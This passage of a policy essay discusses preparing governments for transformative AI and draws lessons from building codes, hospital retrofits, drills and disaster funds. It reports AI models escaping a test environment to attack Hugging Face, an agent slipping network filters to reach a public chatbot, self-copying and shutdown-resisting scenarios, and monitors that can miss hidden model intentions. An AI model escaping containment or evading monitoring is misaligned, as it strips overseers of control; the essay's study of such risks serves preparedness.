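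That argument leaves out some drawbacks of early rules, which can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research. Nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued as a result. The argument can also justify almost any precaution, because there is always some catastrophe that a little more spending might prevent. Sarma and colleagues therefore look first for investments that would be useful whenever transformative AI arrives. For governments, these are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination.

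Other policies make sense only if advanced AI arrives within a certain period, such as strict near-term safety requirements if it is close, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it is not. The table shows what the researchers think should determine the timing of each kind of policy, and what governments need in place first.

| Policy | When to act | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety measures | When a model shows a dangerous capability, even before its release | Access to unreleased models and staff who can test them |
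| Support for research, computing and training | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Steady funding, because programmes take years to mature |
| Help for workers | When job losses, wages or productivity show an effect | Room in the budget, retraining programmes and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs |

A government can wait for job losses before it pays out extra unemployment benefits, but it may need years to pass the laws and build the systems to deliver them. It may therefore have to start that work before the losses appear.

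An investment that would be useful whenever transformative AI arrives may still not be ready in time. If a testing body takes three years to become effective, it has an 86% chance of being ready before AI arrives at a hazard rate of 5% a year, but only 41% at a rate of 30%. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their recommendations would come too late if AI arrives as early as some company leaders expect. They conclude that governments should start immediately and put quick measures first.

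They also want governments to monitor AI more often than once a year. An annual review could have missed the entire rise in scores on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% in May 2025. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85%.

The researchers think governments should reconsider their plans if, for example, AI automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against making the response to any such sign automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed. People also disagree about whether a threshold matters once a model has crossed it. The warning is reasonable, but a government could follow it and keep reassessing without ever acting.

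### Planning by capability

Armed forces and emergency agencies also use capability-based planning to prepare without a reliable forecast. Officials ask what a government would need to be able to do in many possible crises, instead of ranking the crises by likelihood. Mengesha and colleagues apply this method to AI in a pilot study from the summer of 2026. Such a plan can include a risk that is too uncertain for the UK's official register.

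Officials could plan for an AI emergency without knowing whether it was likely to happen in 2027 or 2040. For example, they could suppose that an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud computers tonight, then work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it would consult, and whether it could legally make the cloud company shut the machines down.

The first step is to choose the scenarios. Planners can easily fill a list with whatever worries them at the time. Terrorism accounted for 12 of the 15 scenarios that the US government used for national planning in the 2000s. To limit this bias, Mengesha and colleagues took four classes of crisis (loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI) and divided each by three yes-or-no questions, which gives eight combinations per class. For loss of control, the questions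 were whether access to the AI was concentrated, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had improved itself repeatedly. If several scenarios fitted a combination, the team chose the most severe.

The second step is to list what a government might have to do. Each capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a model or cutting off computing power. The team listed 65 and asked the same questions about each one in every scenario:

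- Is it relevant to this crisis?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How effective would it be, on a three-point scale?
- How much harm would it do to others, on a three-point scale?

The last step is to apply a decision rule. A cautious government might want capabilities that help in as many scenarios as possible without causing severe harm. Another might fund only those that could change the outcome of a crisis, or only those that have no substitute in the worst cases. The ratings stay the same under each rule, so officials can compare rules without rating the capabilities again.

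### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and at most two people rated each one. Under most decision rules, the highest-ranked capabilities were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. They suggest that if this ranking holds up, governments could start on coordination before agreeing on dates or how much risk to accept.

The ranking changed when the team counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome of a crisis without causing severe harm. Mobilising institutions met that test in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems met it in 32%. The cheap measures that officials could most easily agree on might therefore rarely be enough, and a government that took only those could look better prepared than it was.

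Existing institutions could partly handle biological and cyber crises. The gap between the capabilities a crisis needed and those a government could improvise was 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks, compared with 57% for concentration of power and 62% for loss of control. Public health agencies and computer emergency teams already exist, but no comparable body has years of experience with an AI system that resists shutdown.

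Loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities, and the response would fail if any of the 12 were missing. If a government had a 90% chance of having each one ready, independently of the others, its chance of having all 12 would be only 28%. At 80% each, it would be 7%, and at 99%, 89%. If this is even roughly right, closing the last few gaps matters most, and a government that pays for half of the capabilities may get almost no protection against loss of control. The spending would still help in other crises, since nine of the 13 were useful in scenarios short of extinction. The other four, needed only in the worst cases, all involved containing computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure.

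These results are weak evidence about which capabilities any government should build. The researchers supplied the ratings themselves. For actions no state has taken, they could only make informed guesses about whether a government could improvise them and how well they would work. They assumed a generally competent government and did not examine what any real one can do. A full assessment would cover about 1,800 combinations of capability and scenario, most of which would need several experts.

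The method also depends on timing more than it seems to. The team compared its scenarios with five futures for 2030 that the UK government had described, and each scenario was possible in at least two of them. But only about 14% of the scenarios fitted the "Slow Burn" future, in which AI develops slowly. If that future is the right one, a government could postpone much of this work until after 2030. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies which capabilities to have, but not when to invest in them. To decide when to invest, a planner still needs the hazard rate and the lead time.

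Britain could adopt the method fairly easily. In 2026, it assessed all 23 of its national capabilities for responding to crises, and for the first time had a team look for weaknesses in the assessment. But no department is responsible for working out what the whole government would need in an AI crisis. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each type of crisis now, and checking which officials already have working relationships with AI companies and allied governments. They cite research by Chatham House, a British policy institute, which found that officials built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, rather than beforehand.

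This is more urgent because new laws require companies to report serious AI incidents to governments. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027. A report is of little use if the office that receives it can't investigate the incident or order anyone to contain it.

### Did OpenAI dismantle its Preparedness team?

Companies need governance capacity too, and they can reorganise it much faster than governments can. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe and plan safeguards. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

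OpenAI denied the report, saying that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its first version of the story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), nobody disputes that different people are responsible for different risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

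The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a team. Calcalistech reports that OpenAI described the change as a deeper integration of safety into development. That could be an improvement, because the Hugging Face attack began in the company's research systems, where safety staff need to work closely with engineers. But specialists in separate groups may miss a danger that spans their subjects, and a safety budget inside a larger team is easier to cut unnoticed. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the heads of ethics and of safety systems had also left by mid-August. None of this shows whether OpenAI had more or less capacity after July, because neither side published how many people were doing the work.

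### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is better documented. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. On 7 August, it concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

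OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance, so it knew what to look for, but many of the safeguards it needed at that level did not yet exist. During the emergency, its engineers built stronger barriers around programs that ran code written by AI and separated risky work from the internet. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

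OpenAI wrote that its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest: internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs. That monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

The August work did not prevent a second failure. On 20 September, an AI agent that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report: "The incident exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions." The pause ended on 1 October.

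OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its first guidelines for the written safety arguments it now wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system also stops the models if it fails. Under the August procedures, the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Stopping a model therefore now takes much less time than those procedures allowed for raising an alert and checking it.

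The monitors are also limited because they rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown does not always reflect what the model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

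The pauses show that a company can build a lot of capacity in a few weeks once an incident has made the need obvious. But waiting for an incident is risky. OpenAI had time to build safeguards because neither incident was a catastrophe and because it could switch off the source of the danger while it worked. It could not have switched off a model running on computers outside its control. A government facing a dangerous model in a private company would be in a worse position, because it can't order a pause unless it already has the legal power to do so and staff who understand what to stop.

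### Work that cannot wait for better AI

Governments might hope to leave some preparation to future AI systems, much as funders might save money to hire AI researchers later. These systems could probably draft a detailed emergency plan in minutes, so writing one today may seem wasteful.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine when it is safe to leave problems to a superintelligence that does what people want. They expect that AI capable of doing research will compress decades of progress into years or months and force a series of hard-to-reverse decisions. These decisions include how to control new weapons of mass destruction, how to prevent dictatorships that depend on AI, and who may claim resources in space.

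Some of these problems could arrive before any superintelligence that could help solve them. For example, AI might make it easier to build a biological weapon before it can design a reliable defence. Other problems have to be settled early because the chance to settle them will disappear. Countries may find it easier to agree on sharing power or resources while none of them knows who will lead in AI. Governments also have to decide in advance how far officials may rely on AI advice, or officials may be unable to use it in a crisis.

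This gives planners a way to divide the work without knowing the date. They can put off detailed analysis until AI makes it easier, provided someone can check the results. They need to start early on legal powers, agreements between countries and working relationships with companies, because these depend on people and procedures that better AI may not speed up much. The European Commission's power to fine the developers of general-purpose models began more than five years after its first draft of the AI Act. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, more than 50 years' worth of that progress would happen in the time such a law took.

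## Which rules have kept preparation going without a forecast?

Legal powers take years to create, as those in the European Union's AI Act did, but they can then stay in force for decades without another vote. A grant programme, however, must be renewed in every budget. If it has a 95% chance of being renewed each year, it has about a 21% chance of lasting 30 years.

A legislature usually passes a building code once, soon after a disaster, when concern is high. The code then applies to every new project, whether or not anyone remembers the disaster, and opponents have to win a vote to repeal it. The cost hardly appears in public budgets, because builders pay it and pass most of it on to buyers. Designers only need to know how hard the ground is likely to shake during the building's life, so they can work without a predicted date.

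### Japan's 1981 code at Kobe

In June 1978, an earthquake off Miyagi badly damaged the city of Sendai, and Japan responded by rewriting its building code. From June 1981, engineers had to design buildings to come through moderate shaking with little damage and to remain standing, even if damaged, in severe shaking.

Japan's 1981 building code had been in force for nearly 14 years when the Kobe earthquake struck in January 1995. A Ministry of Construction survey of central Kobe found that more than a quarter of the buildings from before the code had collapsed or been severely damaged, compared with fewer than one in ten of the newer ones. About three-quarters of the newer buildings had little or no damage, compared with about a third of the older ones.

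The way the older buildings failed suggests that the code explains much of the difference, though they had also had more time to rot and rust. Japan improved its rules for concrete columns in 1971, and concrete buildings built after that did significantly better at Kobe, mainly because their columns were stronger. Watanabe found in *Lessons Learned from the Kobe Earthquake* that precast, prestressed concrete buildings performed remarkably well, especially those designed under recent rules.

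Japan tightened the rules for wooden houses again in 2000. When earthquakes struck the town of Mashiki in 2016, about 28% of the wooden houses built before the 1981 code collapsed, compared with 9% of those built from 1981 to 2000 and 2% of later ones.

### Chile and Haiti

Haiti's earthquake of January 2010 had a magnitude of 7.0. Chile's, six weeks later, had a magnitude of 8.8 and released about 500 times as much energy. FIU's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath* gives death tolls of 222,570 in Haiti and 562 in Chile. Haiti's toll is disputed, but even one of the lowest estimates, 46,000, is about 80 times Chile's. The damage in Chile cost nearly four times as much as in Haiti, so Chile's building code protected lives much better than property.

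Engineers quoted in Scientific American's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti* credit Chile's inspections and its building code, which is comparable to California's, and say Haiti's codes were missing or badly enforced. In Chile, a building's first owner, usually its developer, is also liable for structural defects for ten years.

But Chile and Haiti differ in many other ways. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are Chile's building codes getting too much credit?* notes that income per person was 11 times higher in Chile, and that Chileans remembered the magnitude 9.5 earthquake of 1960, while Haiti's previous major earthquake was in 1842. Haiti's earthquake was also shallower and struck right beside the capital.

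Chile's own history is better evidence because the buildings being compared are all in one country. A 1985 earthquake there killed 177 people and mostly damaged older buildings, many of unreinforced masonry, while newer ones did well. Chile then tightened its code and made further substantial changes in 1993 and 1996, according to ENR's *Chile's Quake Damage Mitigated by Past Lessons*.

### What a code costs

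Building codes are good value partly because strengthening a building is cheap before it is built. The International Code Council's *New National Institute of Building Sciences Study on Mitigation* reports that adopting the 2018 US model codes saves $12 for every $1 spent on earthquake protection, and $11 across earthquakes, floods and hurricanes. The full study, the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020), puts the cost at about $1 billion a year and the benefit at about $13 billion. It found a lower return, $6 for every $1, on federal mitigation grants, which mostly pay for work on existing property.

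The Council publishes the model codes, so it has an interest in a high figure. The study also compares the 2018 codes with standards from around 1990, so the ratio covers nearly three decades of improvements and is little help in estimating the value of the next one. Still, earthquake codes would be worth having even if the study overstated their benefits fivefold.

### Türkiye's amnesties

Türkiye introduced a modern seismic code in 1998 and updated it in 2007 and 2018. After an earthquake near İzmit killed more than 17,000 people in 1999, the country also began using private firms to inspect new buildings. But this system covered only 19 of the 81 provinces until 2011. Until 2019, owners and contractors could also choose the firm that inspected their work, so a firm that often refused approval risked losing customers.

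Governments also repeatedly granted amnesties to people who had broken the rules. In 2018, weeks before a general election, parliament let owners register illegal buildings for a fee. Owners described the buildings themselves, no engineer had to check them, and the law made earthquake safety the owner's responsibility. An official of Turkey's union of engineers and architects later told the BBC that up to 75,000 buildings in the south had received amnesties.

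In February 2023, two earthquakes struck that region and killed more than 53,000 people in Türkiye. There seems to be no public count of the collapsed buildings that had an amnesty. Many of the buildings that collapsed were older than the 1998 code, and in parts of Antakya the shaking was stronger than the level assumed in the code. But modern buildings collapsed too, including a 12-storey block in Antakya that was about ten years old. The amnesties probably did most harm by leading developers to expect that the government would eventually forgive violations.

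A rule for hospitals worked much better. From 2013, the health ministry required large new hospitals in the most dangerous zones to be built on flexible bearings that absorb shaking, and several of them kept working in 2023. The ministry was the customer as well as the regulator, so it had a strong reason to check the work.

### California's hospitals

Some Turkish hospitals stayed standing in the 2023 earthquakes but were unusable. In KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions*, the engineer Jonathan Stewart cites them as a reason for California to require more than that hospitals stay standing. After the 1971 Sylmar earthquake, the state required new hospitals to be able to keep operating after an earthquake. Like any code for new buildings, that rule left the old ones as they were. If a city replaces 1.5% of its buildings each year,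 nearly two-thirds of the old ones will still be there after 30 years.

In 1994, after the Northridge earthquake, California passed a law, SB 1953, that required old hospital buildings to be safe from collapse by 2008 and able to keep working after an earthquake by 2030. The state's Department of Health Care Access and Information (HCAI) enforces the rules. HCAI's *Changes to Seismic Safety Law* lists 17 laws from 2000 to 2024 that amended or added to them. Some required reports or provided grants, but several postponed the 2008 deadline. The last postponement moved it to 2025 for hospitals that were rebuilding.

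Hospitals did eventually finish most of the work. The number of buildings in the highest risk class fell from more than 1,000 in 2001 to about 251, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Ninety percent of California's acute care healthcare facilities*, and by late 2024 only about 20 hospitals still had a building that failed the first standard. By luck, no earthquake as destructive as Northridge struck California during the delays, which made the extensions look less risky than they were.

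The legislature nearly postponed the second deadline as well. In 2024, it passed a bill allowing hospitals to apply for up to five more years, and no legislator voted against it, according to the California Hospital Association's *2024 Legislative Scorecard* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a major earthquake was certain and only its timing was in doubt, Fresnoland reported. He signed a narrower law that lets small, rural and financially distressed hospitals, among others, apply for up to three more years. By August 2026, the state had approved five of the 42 applicants, rejected seven and was waiting for the others to respond to its comments, according to HCAI (2026).

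Unlike an ordinary building code, a deadline therefore gives opponents repeated chances to delay the work. Each time the date approaches, the hospitals that have not done the work ask for more time, and legislators have to vote on the rule again.

California has reduced this problem by adding intermediate deadlines. Hospitals had to submit an evaluation by January 2024, a plan by January 2026 and construction documents by March 2026, and they need a building permit by March 2028. By late March 2026, 343 of 406 hospitals had submitted plans, 16 already met the 2030 standard, and 47 had sent nothing, according to HCAI (2026). Four years before the final deadline, the state can see which hospitals are falling behind.

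By August, 80% of the state's 3,357 hospital buildings met the structural standard for 2030, but 644 were expected only to stay standing in an earthquake. Hospitals planned to strengthen 383 of these and stop providing acute care in another 191. Many structurally sound buildings still require work on the pipes, ceilings and equipment that a hospital needs to operate.

Money is the main obstacle. A 2019 RAND study, funded by the hospital association, put the cost of meeting the 2030 standard at between $34 billion and $143 billion, or more than $92 million per building on average. By August 2026, the state had awarded small and rural hospitals $18.2 million in grants, about a fifth of the average cost for one building. Nurses' unions reply that most hospitals can afford the work and, as Cathy Kennedy, a president of the California Nurses Association, put it, "have had 30 years to do this".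 Both sides have a point, since the most profitable quarter of hospitals had margins of at least 13% in early 2024, while the bottom quarter were losing money.

Refusing an extension can push a hospital to find money for a retrofit. After Newsom vetoed a bill in 2022 that would have given Alameda Hospital more time, its owners used a local property tax to help back a loan for a $25 million retrofit. They have since applied for a delay. In November 2026, a hospital district on the Mendocino coast considered an interest-only loan that would leave $18.4 million due in 2033 (Coryell, 2026, *Board meeting today on Mendocino Coast hospital district's proposed loan*).

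Other hospitals will close. Ventura County plans to shut Santa Paula Hospital, which won't meet the 2030 standard, and has no money to replace it (Orozco, 2026, *Santa Paula Hospital will close with no plans for a replacement*). The county's proposed alternative has no emergency room. Legislators find it hard to refuse hospitals more time because closures would deprive patients of care every day, while a damaging earthquake might not come for decades.

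### Apartment buildings in Los Angeles

Los Angeles set a much shorter deadline. Its 2015 ordinance covers wood-framed apartment buildings with a weak, open ground floor, often used for parking, and older concrete buildings that may shatter in an earthquake. The owner's obligation begins when the city sends an order. Owners of wood-framed buildings then have seven years to finish strengthening the building or demolish it, with earlier deadlines for plans and permits.

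Only 608 buildings, about 5%, had been retrofitted by February 2018, according to California Construction News (2018). By March 2019 the share was 14%, according to KFI AM 640's *14% of Soft-Story Structures Compliant With 2015 L.A. Seismic Retrofit Law* (2019). Vasquez, writing for the earthquake website Temblor, later put it at almost 70% of more than 12,000 buildings. The true figure may have been higher, because the city's records wrongly listed some retrofitted buildings as unfinished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles’ building earthquake retrofit data have been outdated for years* (2024).

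Weinstein Construction, a contractor that sells retrofits, reports in its *Greater Los Angeles Soft Story retrofitting History* that the engineer Keith Porter estimated owners had spent $1.3 billion on 8,100 retrofits covering 117,000 homes. That is about $160,000 per building, or $11,000 per home. Landlords can charge tenants up to half of the cost, capped at $38 a month. An owner with rental income can usually borrow against it, but a hospital that loses money can't easily get a loan.

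Owners of the concrete buildings have 25 years to retrofit them, and none had finished by March 2019. Weinstein Construction's *Widespread Support for Soft-Story Retrofit Laws* cites a US Geological Survey simulation in which a magnitude 7.8 earthquake causes 50 such buildings in Southern California to collapse at least partly, killing as many as 7,500 people. The Survey has put the chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles area at about 60% over 30 years, or 3% a year. The longer deadline makes the work affordable, but at that rate it raises the chance of an earthquake before the deadline from 19% over seven years to 53% over 25.

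| | California hospitals | Wood-framed apartments in Los Angeles | Concrete buildings in Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Hospitals, with small grants for some | Owners and tenants | Owners and tenants |
| Time allowed | 14 years to prevent collapse, about 35 to stay usable | 7 years from the order | 25 years from the order |
| If the deadline passes | Acute care must stop in the building, but the state has often granted delays | The city attorney can pursue the owner | Final deadline not reached |
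| Progress | 80% of buildings met the 2030 structural standard by August 2026 | Almost 70% finished | None finished by March 2019 |

The length of the deadline and the cost of the work changed together, so these cases can't show which mattered more. Nearby cities with similar rules have also had very different results. Beverly Hills had completed retrofits on about 84% of its targeted buildings five and a half years after its programme began (Beverly Hills Courier, *Seismic Retrofits Completed at Approximately 84% of Targeted Beverly Hills Buildings*, 2024). By January 2026, owners in Culver City had completed retrofits on 58 of the 394 non-exempt buildings (City of Culver City, *Seismic Retrofit Program*).

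The penalties may matter as much as the time allowed. Los Angeles can take a single landlord to court, but California's main penalty for hospitals could close them. Politicians therefore hesitate to use it, and hospital managers know this.

### Do drills change what people do?

Strong buildings protect people who have forgotten the danger, but escaping a tsunami depends on what people do in the first few minutes. Governments try to help people remember what to do by holding drills on fixed dates. Japan has marked Disaster Prevention Day every 1 September since 1960, on the anniversary of the 1923 earthquake that killed about 105,000 people in and around Tokyo. For many years, participants in its national drill rehearsed for the predicted Tokai earthquake. The ShakeOut, an earthquake drill, began in Southern California in 2008, when about five million people signed up to practise dropping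 to the floor, taking cover and holding on. Many other places have since adopted it.

The strongest evidence that drills can save lives comes from Kamaishi, the Japanese city whose breakwater failed in the 2011 tsunami. Its schools had taught children to run for high ground without waiting for instructions, and all but five of nearly 3,000 pupils survived. Many were at school or near a hill when the earthquake struck, so the training doesn't explain every survival. But pupils at one junior high school ran early, took younger children with them, and moved higher when their first refuge looked unsafe.

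In the same city, drills also taught some people to go to the wrong place. Residents of the Unosumai district had practised gathering at a local disaster centre because it was easier to reach than the official refuge on higher ground. Many went there in 2011, and about 160 people died when the tsunami flooded it.

There is less evidence that drills change what people do while the ground is shaking. Michael Lindell and colleagues surveyed people in Christchurch, New Zealand, and Hitachi, Japan, about the 2011 earthquakes. The most common reaction in both cities was to freeze. People in Christchurch were more likely to drop and take cover than those in Hitachi, despite Japan's long tradition of drills. Evaluations of the ShakeOut are also hard to interpret, because people who volunteer for a drill are probably better prepared to begin with.

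### When rules last

Rules have worked best when they applied to people who already needed permission, such as builders about to start construction. An official can refuse a permit for an unsafe design with little harm to the public, but closing a working hospital is much harder. Retrofit rules cover buildings already in use, where no permit is pending, so they need deadlines. Those deadlines have worked better when owners could raise the money and officials could punish delay without harming the public.

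An independent inspector also has to check the work. Chile and Türkiye both had modern building codes, but Chilean developers were liable for ten years, while many Turkish developers could choose their inspector and hope for an amnesty. So a government that wants a rule to last has to resist both repealing it and forgiving violations.

Even the successful rules were adopted only after disasters. Chile's followed the 1960 earthquake, Japan's 1981 code followed the one off Miyagi, and California's hospital laws followed Sylmar and Northridge. The rules kept some preparation going long after most people had stopped thinking about the earthquakes. Haiti had gone 168 years without a major earthquake, so it had no recent surge of public concern that could lead to such a law.

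## Which permanent bodies and funds have lasted, and which have not?

A building code costs a government little once it is in force. But the government has to find money every year for people to watch volcanoes, replace expired medicines and settle insurance claims, even in the many years without a disaster.

Four features might help a body or fund survive those years. It could have income outside the annual budget, such as a levy. It could do work that people need even when there is no disaster. The law could require it to report regularly on how well prepared the country is. And one agency or official could be responsible for it, so that everyone knows whom to blame if it fails.

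### A volcano team without a levy

The US Volcano Disaster Assistance Program (VDAP), founded in 1986 after the Nevado del Ruiz disaster, has lasted 40 years without a protected income. The US Geological Survey (USGS) employs its scientists, and until 2025 the foreign aid agency USAID helped pay for them. *Volcano Disaster Assistance Program (VDAP) 2020 Mid-Term Evaluation* (Sarmiento, Ramsey and colleagues, 2021) reports that the government spent $21.8 million on the programme in fiscal years 2018 to 2020, or about $7.3 million a year. The two agencies planned its budget in five-year cycles, which gave it some stability.

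USAID's *Volcano Disaster Assistance Program* (2022) reports that the agency has contributed more than $56 million to the programme since 1986, and that VDAP has responded to over 70 major crises at more than 50 volcanoes. In 2010, VDAP helped Indonesian scientists interpret satellite data before Mount Merapi's largest eruption in over a century. Officials evacuated more than 279,000 people, which USAID estimates saved at least 10,000 lives. Even if VDAP deserved credit for only a tenth of those lives and had achieved nothing else, USAID would have spent about $56,000 per life saved. This excludes spending by USGS and Indonesia, but the programme still looks like very good value.

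VDAP is also busy between major eruptions, doing the same kind of work as in an emergency but on a smaller scale. In 2016, its staff answered about a dozen requests a week from foreign colleagues, on anything from faulty software to signs of volcanic unrest (Augliere, 2016, *Life-saving diplomacy*). They followed satellite data from more than 100 volcanoes and kept enough tested equipment in a warehouse for two full crises. Countries keep the instruments they receive, so the team is always building more.

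The two agencies' agreement for 2017 to 2022 required a midterm evaluation. The evaluators reported in 2021 that monitoring begun with VDAP's help was continuing at all ten observatories they examined, despite staff turnover and tight budgets. But VDAP wrote the evaluation questions, and one of the evaluators worked for the programme. Some countries were also reluctant to disclose whether donated instruments still worked.

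Nobody in the United States is clearly to blame if a warning fails abroad. "It's their job, not ours, to mitigate their risk," John Pallister, then the chief of VDAP, told Augliere.

In January 2025, USGS's *Award Winning U.S. Geological Survey Partnership* (2025) reported that VDAP had won an international prize and had 24 experts. Within weeks, the Trump administration began dismantling USAID, VDAP's partner. By July, the State Department had taken USAID's place, according to USGS's slides *Volcano Hazards Program Updates* (2025), which also reported continuing staff shortages in the wider volcano programme. Congress then moved most humanitarian aid into a State Department account and cut the total by 37%, as USGLC's *Congress reaches agreement on FY26 international affairs spending* reports.

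VDAP was still working in March 2026, when it ran a week-long workshop on lava flows in El Salvador, where lava last flowed in 1917 (Kauai Now's *Volcano Watch* (2026)). Its budget since USAID closed does not appear to be public. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2026) has asked Congress to cut the USGS volcano programme from $37.5 million to $29.5 million for 2027, and the department's description of that programme doesn't mention VDAP.

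The team probably survived the loss of USAID, its main partner, because another agency employed its scientists. If they had worked for USAID, they would have lost their jobs along with everyone else there.

### Levies in New Zealand and Finland

New Zealand has charged a levy for disaster insurance since 1945. Homeowners pay it with their insurance premiums, and the money goes into a fund that the Natural Hazards Commission manages. The insurance covers about 95% of homes, according to the World Forum of Catastrophe Programmes. The fund mostly pays for relief, but the levy has also supported research and GeoNet, the network that monitors the country's earthquakes and volcanoes.

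Smaller disasters keep the commission in practice. After floods and a cyclone in early 2023, it received 11,394 claims costing NZ$257 million.

The Canterbury earthquakes of 2010 and 2011 were far beyond this scale. The fund held about NZ$6 billion before the first of them, and the claims eventually exhausted it. The levy had brought in money for 65 years, but the commission, then called the Earthquake Commission, had too few staff to spend it well. It had only 22 in 2010 and had to hire hundreds more in a hurry. Many homeowners waited years for repairs, and builders had to redo some of them. A public inquiry in 2020 found that the commission had been badly unprepared.

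The government tripled the levy in 2012, from 5 to 15 cents per NZ$100 of cover. It is now 16 cents, and in November 2025 ministers deferred a Treasury recommendation to raise it to 24 cents, citing the cost of living (Insurance Business' *NHC secures record reinsurance cover but taxpayer gap remains*). The scheme covers a building for up to NZ$300,000, so the increase would cost most homeowners up to NZ$240 a year before tax. In an insurance industry survey a few months earlier, 30% of respondents were willing to pay NZ$200 more and half were not (Scoop's *Insurance Accessibility Key As Government Reviews Natural Hazards Levy*).

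By June 2026, the fund had recovered to about NZ$800 million. The commission had also bought a record NZ$12.3 billion of reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers (Libatique, 2026, *NHC lands record reinsurance deal as global markets back New Zealand*). But the reinsurers pay only once claims exceed NZ$2.2 billion, so taxpayers would have to cover up to NZ$1.4 billion after the fund ran out. A levy funds the scheme, so its income doesn't depend on the annual budget. But ministers set the levy, and they raised it sharply only after a disaster.

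Finland funds its emergency stocks through a small levy that buyers of petrol, diesel, electricity and other energy pay along with their energy taxes. The money goes into a fund outside the state budget, which the National Emergency Supply Agency has managed since 1993. The agency holds fuel, grain and medical supplies. The government sets targets for some of these in months of normal consumption, so nobody has to predict when a crisis will come. The agency sells and replaces grain and fuel as they age, and plans for shortages with a large network of companies.

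In March 2020, Finland opened its stock of protective equipment while many other countries were badly short of masks. Some of the masks were years old, and the agency managing the stock soon had to buy more. It ordered about €10 million worth from two suppliers, and the first masks to arrive were unfit for hospitals. It had been clear who was responsible, and the agency's chief executive resigned within days, but the agency survived.

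Sweden had no fund comparable to Finland's and disposed of most of its civil emergency stocks after the Cold War. This suggests that the levy helped Finland keep its warehouses full, but Finland's 1,300-kilometre border with Russia may have mattered more.

### Dikes and influenza

The Dutch Delta Fund spends more than €1 billion a year on flood protection, freshwater and the upkeep of waterways, and its plans extend more than a decade ahead. Most of its money comes from the national budget, but it is harder to cut than an ordinary programme. A law that took effect in 2012 created the fund and the post of Delta Commissioner, who proposes a programme of work every year. The government has to send that programme to parliament with the budget, so a minister who wanted to postpone a dike would have to do it in public.

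The Netherlands passed this law even though its last catastrophe, a North Sea flood that killed 1,836 people, was in 1953. Near-floods in 1993 and 1995 and the flooding of New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina in 2005 had renewed concern, but the country also had institutions that kept attention on flood risk. Regional water authorities, some dating from the Middle Ages, collect their own taxes and pay half the cost of strengthening the main dikes they manage. They also pump water out of low-lying land every day, and residents would notice within weeks if they stopped.

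The Dutch flood safety standard limits yearly risk, so it doesn't depend on predicting when a flood will happen. By 2050, nobody living behind the main dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood.

The World Health Organization's influenza surveillance network has lasted since 1952, mainly because influenza returns every year. Laboratories in about 130 countries collect samples and send some to a few specialised centres. Twice a year, experts use the results to recommend which strains the next vaccines should contain. The laboratories will therefore already have the staff, the tests and a routine for sharing samples if a dangerous new strain appears.

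Most of the network's money comes from national governments, which need the information for their own vaccination programmes. The network nearly broke down in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Under a 2011 agreement, manufacturers contribute about $28 million a year, equal to half of the network's estimated running costs at the time, and promise some of their pandemic vaccines and drugs to WHO.

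The network's weakness is that it practises mainly for influenza. Many of its laboratories were among the first in their countries to test for Covid-19, but there was no equivalent worldwide system for coronaviruses. The United States, which hosts one of the specialised centres, left WHO in January 2026, so the network may soon get less American help.

### California's mobile hospitals

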